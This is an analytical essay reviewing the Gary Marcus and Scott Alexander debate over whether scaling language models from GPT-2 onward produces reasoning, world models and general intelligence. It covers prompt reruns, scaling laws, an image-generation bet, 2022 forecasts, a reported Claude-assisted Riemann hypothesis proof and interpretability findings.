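This is a useful corrective to Alexander's scores, but it is also a shaky measurement. With samples of this size, the results are about as consistent with no improvement as with a gain of ten percentage points. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) had explained that they designed the prompts to be hard and threw out any that a game running on GPT-3 handled sensibly. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged anyone from using the collection to measure progress, but used it that way themselves two years later.

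Grading accounts for part of the disagreement. Davis and Marcus also ran the six prompts from Alexander's second set, one of them slightly reworded, and recorded three successes, one flawed answer and two failures. They counted their model's answer about the lawyer in the bathing suit as a failure, while Alexander had given his model's answer half a point. The two answers began almost word for word the same, so both sides were probably using the same model, text-davinci-002. Prompt wording also matters. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that every model tested was sensitive to it. The original GPT-3 often gave no usable answer unless the prompt ended with a word such as "Answer". This supports Alexander's suspicion that some failures came from badly posed questions, but it also means that a model that succeeds on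 one phrasing may fail on another.

The prompts had also been public for some time, the GPT-3 set for nearly two years and the GPT-2 set for almost two and a half. Marcus passed on a suggestion that OpenAI might have added them to its secret training data. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, raised a similar suspicion. Its author had once asked GPT-3 to explain a spurious correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets and got a variety of nonsense, but the new model gave the same sensible reply every time. Davis and Marcus found the new model much less variable in general, which could explain the repeated reply without any coaching on this question. Alexander also tried a similar example alongside each of his first nine prompts and saw no sign of cheating, although he didn't publish those examples.

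The question came up again with the release of GPT-4. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that it answered all 15 of Alexander's prompts correctly. Some commenters suspected that the prompts were in its training data. One replied that the blog posts on the web contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that just copied its training text would have repeated the mistakes. That is a good argument against accidental copying, but it doesn't rule out that someone at OpenAI wrote better answers for the model to learn from. Another commenter changed a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is better evidence than the perfect score.

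The hardest problem for Alexander is that the full title of his post credits "AI Size" for the improvement. According to Ye and colleagues, text-davinci-002 differed from the 2020 GPT-3 in how OpenAI trained it. Its base model had learned from billions of lines of computer code as well as ordinary text, and OpenAI had then tuned it on answers written by people and on model-generated answers that people had given the top score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a related kind of tuning, found that people preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Preference is not the same as reasoning, but the result makes it unsafe to attribute the improvement to size.

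A somewhat cleaner comparison came from a blogger who tried some of the GPT-2 prompts on GPT-3 in 2020, through the same text game but before most of this extra training. GPT-3 handled the prompts about the anvil, the acid and a simple chain of logic, but put eight cookies on three plates that held one each.

The rerun supports the narrower of Alexander's claims. If a later model from the same family can count trophies, then GPT-2's failure did not reflect a permanent limit of that family. The rerun can't show how much of the gain came from size, or whether the remaining mistakes would also disappear in later models.

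### Whether world models are something extra

Alexander's second post that month disputed Marcus's inference that the models' failures called for "different approaches". GPT-2 had roughly a billion parameters and GPT-3 roughly a hundred billion. Alexander put the human brain at 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible because nobody knows how to convert brain connections into parameters. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He found it strange to conclude from this that no such network could ever match a brain. The comparison shows how little Marcus could infer from two small networks, though it doesn't establish how large a network would have to be to match a brain.

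Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old girl, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. These percentages match 11 and 9.5 out of 15, a gap of one and a half questions. One child's score doesn't show how children in general would do, but a five-year-old surely has some model of the world, so missing a quarter of these questions cannot show that a system lacks one. A similar score doesn't show that GPT-3 had one either, since it could have reached its answers by quite different means.

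Alexander thought that enough pattern-matching becomes a world model. He returned to the idea that the brain learns by predicting, and suggested that its predictions grow more abstract at each layer until the top ones behave roughly like logic. He pointed out that when one part of the brain dies, another can often take over, which suggests that its regions are built in similar ways. He also argued that the few million years since humans split from chimpanzees were enough to enlarge the brain but hardly enough to redesign it. Both arguments support the idea that enlarging a brain without redesigning it can produce reasoning, but they concern brains that already had senses and bodies, so they don't show that text is a good enough place to start. Alexander was close to 50-50 on the theory and objected mainly to Marcus treating it as ruled out.

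Some of Scott Alexander's other evidence was weaker. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told Uzbek peasants that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. He asked what color the bears there were. One man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Scott Alexander took such answers to mean that people acquire formal reasoning from their culture. But the man added that nobody could settle the question from words alone, and that he would believe an old man who had been there. He seems to have been reasoning well from a different rule about evidence.

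In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus dismissed the Luria material on other grounds, arguing that building a machine that makes human mistakes doesn't entitle anyone to announce a general intelligence. His main complaint was that Alexander had described him as saying GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus said that he weighs evidence and had never claimed proof. He also objected to being cast as a lone crank when Melanie Mitchell, Judea Pearl, Emily Bender and many others had doubts too.

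In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander explained that he had meant "prove" colloquially, changed the wording anyway, and ended the exchange, noting that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days. Marcus was right to object to the word, since his 2020 essay hedges with "so far" and "consider". But the essay also says that anything in GPT-2 that looks like genuine understanding "is an illusion", so a reader might understandably miss the hedges.

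Marcus and Alexander were closer than they sounded. Marcus gave a 90% chance that general intelligence would need a paradigm shift, and Alexander gave 60%. For Marcus, a shift would include making a language model just one part of a larger system, such as one with a memory for storing and looking up explicit statements. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that differed from GPT-3 only in size could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. This test was more useful than the trophies because it committed him in advance.

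### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

Both men assumed that general intelligence exists, whether or not GPT-2 was a step toward it. Steven Pinker, the psychologist Marcus had studied under, did not. Later that month, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI, published Pinker's essay along with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022).

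Pinker found most definitions of artificial general intelligence either circular ("smarter than humans in every way") or mystical. He would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The same basketball play can be clever if a team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose, so he thought there were as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expected engineers to build better and better gadgets, but saw no reason to suppose that the best driver would also make a good babysitter. He doubted that larger models would stop making the blunders Marcus and Davis had found. Even if they did, he thought, this would not show that people use language the way GPT-3 does, or that GPT-3 was approaching any kind of general intelligence.

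Aaronson admitted that he had no definition and offered the example of a program that says whatever Einstein would say, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If the mind is a kind of computation, such a program is possible in principle, and almost anyone would call it superintelligent. Whether anyone could build it is then an engineering question.

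Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's views on quantum physics and his call for a world government. He added that speed helps little when the number of possible theories is astronomically large, and that science also has to wait for experiments. Aaronson objected that the imaginary program starts with Einstein's talent for finding the right theory among the wrong ones, and the speed is added to that. Aaronson was right, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds.

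The Einstein example shows that a vague word can have clear cases. It barely affects Alexander's argument, because it gives no reason to think that predicting text leads toward an intelligence like Einstein's, and Aaronson did not say that it did. Pinker's objection is a more serious challenge. If intelligence is not a single quantity, then "more power" need not produce more of it, and "a step toward general intelligence" has no obvious direction. Alexander could answer by measuring generality as the range of goals and environments that one system can handle, which fits Pinker's definition. GPT-2 was a step in that sense because a single program could translate, summarize and answer questions, although it did all three badly.

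## The scaling hypothesis after 2019 and how the argument has fared

A stronger form of Alexander's claim that more power would bring more general ability soon became known as the scaling hypothesis. It holds that training larger networks on more data with more computing power is enough, or nearly enough, to produce general intelligence. Alexander's 2019 post made a weaker claim. Other people were also drawing large conclusions from GPT-2.

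### Early versions

In *Implications of GPT-2*, posted on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, the user Gurkenglas went further than Alexander. Because a program has to produce what an intelligent writer would say in order to predict that writer well, Gurkenglas expected that a later version might pass for a person in conversation, and that people could then have it imitate a large group of AI safety researchers working on the field's problems. Another user doubted that GPT-2 could do even simple formal problems and proposed asking it for the median of short lists such as 9, 2, 1, 6, 8. This user expected it to fail at least one time in five, a more definite prediction than any in Alexander's two posts.

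In January 2020, Alexander wrote about playing chess against a version of GPT-2 that Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and researcher, and the programmer Shawn Presser had retrained on written records of chess games. Alexander won, but the model played competitively for much of the game and took one of his rooks, although nothing in its training explained that the strings of letters and numbers described a board. The game showed that GPT-2's design could learn a very different task from new text, but not what a larger model would do. Alexander turned to size in his June 2020 post on GPT-3, where he treated the model's new skill at arithmetic as a sign of what further increases in size might bring.

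Gwern made the full case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after GPT-3 came out. On this view, intelligence consists of simple units and learning rules applied to varied experience at a scale nobody had yet reached. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and otherwise much the same, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Gwern had expected the gains to tail off by 100 billion parameters and was surprised that they didn't.

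The essay also gives a reason for an assumption in Alexander's P ≠ NP example, that training finds the simplest model that predicts well. Gwern compares memorizing sums with learning a general method for addition. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space the method would take, but the internet contains far too many to memorize. Past some point the stored answers take more space than the method, and the network that predicts best is one that can add. This is a conjecture about training, though the later experiment with modular addition fits it.

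Gwern had not always found such reasoning convincing. He wrote that arguing that a perfect predictor must be intelligent "feels too much like a magic trick", because such a predictor might need more text or computing power than exists. He changed his mind when GPT-3 made large gains at a price a company could pay. He still wrongly doubted that many organizations would change course, let alone start an arms race.

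There is little sign that Alexander's post shaped any of this. Gwern traces the hypothesis to early neural network researchers and credits Hans Moravec with estimating decades earlier when computers would be powerful enough. Gwern's influence on Alexander is easier to document, since Alexander's *My Bet* refers readers to Gwern on scaling.

### The law and what it leaves out

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which put numbers on the company's hunch about size. They found that when neither the amount of text nor the length of training holds a model back, its loss depends on its number of parameters, N, in a simple way:

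L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant that they fitted to their results, about 88 trillion. It cancels out in a comparison of two models, so for GPT-2 and GPT-3:

L(175 billion) / L(1.5 billion) = (1.5 / 175)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

The larger model should have a loss about 30% lower. With the constant included, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.60 and the perplexity from 10 to 5. (Gwern describes the loss as having halved, which fits the perplexity better.) Because the exponent is small, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The equation can't hold forever, because it implies that the loss approaches zero, and no program can remove the real uncertainty about what people will write next.

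In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) agreed with the enthusiasts that the loss would keep falling, that it might fall as far as the unpredictability of text allows, and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of human abilities. But nostalgebraist doubted their conclusion because they had not shown how much ability each reduction in loss would bring. The abilities that people mean by "general intelligence" might all depend on a final reduction in loss that is too small to measure and too expensive to achieve.

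The equation does not predict whether a model will have a particular skill, such as arithmetic. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, a version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right only about half the time, while the full model almost always got them right. The equation predicts that the full model's loss will be 18% lower than the smaller one's, but that figure gives no reason to expect reliable addition.

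Nostalgebraist also questioned whether GPT-3 was much smarter than smaller models. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 examples in a prompt, it did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Either prompting failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added little. A larger model may also score better partly because it is better at guessing which task the prompt sets. That makes it harder to interpret GPT-2's scores at different sizes and Alexander's rerun of Marcus's prompts.

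Nostalgebraist therefore predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would remain weak at abstract reasoning, and what little they could do would not achieve much. The author already disowned parts of the draft when posting it. The forecast about abstract reasoning has aged badly, while the distinction between loss and ability has held up much better.

### The bet on pictures

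Alexander's own predictions were easier to check. In June 2022 he bet $100 against Vitor, a commenter on his blog, over image generators. At the time, they tended to include everything a prompt mentioned but combine the elements wrongly. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought this showed that they lacked "an actual internal world model" and that fixing the problem might be as hard as building a general intelligence. Alexander expected a fix to take a few months of research.

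Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any dispute. The hardest prompt was for a picture, in the style of stained glass, of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.

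Alexander declared victory after three months, based on images from Google's Imagen. His readers objected that the details were wrong. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge, had his labelers judge the images, and they passed only one of the five scenes. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. Surge tested DALL-E 3 in January 2024 and passed two scenes. On the final date, GPT-4o got all five on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

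Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* (2025) reports that Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and made all his announcements without consulting Vitor. Alexander apologized.

The result refutes Vitor's suggestion that these scenes required general intelligence, unless GPT-4o had it, which neither man believed. Alexander had expected this to take "a few months", but it took about three years.

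In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that image generators had mastered composition, or building wholes out of parts. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for an image of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

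Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on fresh prompts of similar difficulty, which is a fair answer to the concern about training data. He and Marcus hardly disagreed about the facts on the harder prompts. Alexander had reported that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper, and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and admitted he couldn't prove it. The comparison is shaky because the model has access to the prompt throughout.

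### Five forecasts from 2022

In his second reply to Marcus in June 2022, Alexander also listed five forecasts about language models, with his confidence in each.

| Forecast | Probability | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | True in substance |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Open |
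| When most people agree that AGI exists, it descends in an important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| The same, with no paradigm shift centered on symbolic systems that people add deliberately | 66% | Open |
| The same, with no further paradigm shift at all beyond extras such as sensors and longer inputs | 40% | Open, but looking doubtful |

The forecast about embarrassing errors depends heavily on what "few" means. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander writes that AIs are becoming more intelligent and useful faster than their floor for common sense, meaning the stupidest mistake a model ever makes, is rising. A model can therefore do difficult work and still make an embarrassing error. This view is fairly close to that of Marcus, who has complained about reliability since GPT-2.

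Alexander's own later writing casts doubt on his 40% forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he lists chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as a landmark discovery alongside deep learning and the transformer, and dates it to 2024. If that was a paradigm shift, one has happened since he made the forecast. He could instead call it a small extra, because he never said how large a change had to be to count as a paradigm shift.

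### A proof, and how the model learned to find it

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's language model, Claude. This was fairly close to Alexander's imagined proof of P ≠ NP. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

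The proof is very hard to reconcile with the idea that systems descended from GPT-2 only recombine what people have already written, since nobody had written it before. But it differs importantly from Alexander's scenario, because Alpöge guided the work for months and Lean could reject false steps. Claude therefore did not have to get everything right by prediction alone.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and emphasized these differences. He thought current AI could not have done it alone. He pointed out that the work relied on Lean, a symbolic system, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess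 champion in 1997 and led to little else.

Marcus is right about the tools, and his point bears on Alexander's forecast that AGI would not need deliberately added symbolic systems. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could play only chess, while Claude also writes software and essays. AI also does not always need a guide like Alpöge to do mathematics. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the hundreds of results OpenAI released that October, most of which came from a single prompt.

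Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argues that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. He and Marcus agree that checking made the difference, but disagree about how much of the world can be checked.

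Checking also matters in training, which makes the proof poor evidence of what prediction alone can do. Companies still first train a model to predict text, but they then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. In a common version, the software gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, collects many attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more probable. Unlike GPT-2, a model trained this way can try something and find out whether it worked, and it can learn methods that appear nowhere in its training text.

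The success of current models therefore doesn't show that prediction and scale were enough. They may still have been important, since reinforcement learning needs a model that can already produce some successful attempts. Giving the same reinforcement learning to predictors of different sizes would help separate their contribution from that of reinforcement learning. The change partly supports Alexander's comparison with brains. His 2022 reply had already said that reinforcement learning helps shape the brain's most abstract patterns, so a model that learns by both methods is more like a brain than GPT-2 was. But it also means that prediction was only part of the process that brains and programs were supposed to share.

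### World models, for and against

Researchers can also look inside a network for a world model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) describes work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This requires Claude to track how many characters are already on the line. It represents the count as a position along a coiled curve in six dimensions, which is more precise than using one dimension and takes far fewer than the hundred or so needed to give each possible count its own. It compares the count with the length of the line by rotating one curve against another. Nobody designed this method, and it goes well beyond noting which tokens tend to appear together. It is good evidence that prediction can produce a working model of something, though this model covers only a very small part of the world.

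Keyon Vafa and colleagues found the opposite in a case where the right answer is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the positions of planets very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. Instead of Newton's law, its answers implied a law of gravity that made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems they tested. This counts against Alexander's claim that modeling language "necessarily" involves modeling the world, because a network that can predict well by a shortcut doesn't have to learn what lies behind the data. The failure is not peculiar to machines, since Kepler also described orbits accurately without knowing the law of gravity.

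### What Marcus and Alexander say now

Marcus still holds that scaling is not enough. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Under Alexander's post about the bet, a commenter who was evidently Marcus said his 2022 position was that "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning". That is narrower than what he wrote in 2020, when he took GPT-2's failures as a sign that it was time to consider other approaches. It is also harder to refute, because the leading models no longer rely on pure scaling of training data. If reinforcement learning and Lean count as other approaches, he can fairly say that the field took his advice, though he did not expect networks like GPT-2 to remain central to it.

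Alexander has kept and refined his 2019 argument. In the 2026 essay on prediction, he says that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a math problem is thinking about math. He argues that prediction similarly shaped both brains and language models, and that both probably contain world models as a result. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the training task alone that a model cannot reason, but finding out what a particular model has learned takes experiments like Anthropic's and Vafa's.

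Alexander is also less committed to scale than he might seem, and he allows that AI progress may stall. *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already smart enough in a sense, but that it gets confused, makes things up, and is poor at acting on its own and understanding its situation.

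In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that a wall might not delay AI progress much. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted t years a t/(t + x) chance of lasting at least x more. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. The calculation rests on a single past interval, so it can't support much confidence. The argument also differs from the 2019 one, because it would hold even if language models were the wrong design and GPT-2 had been a step toward something else.
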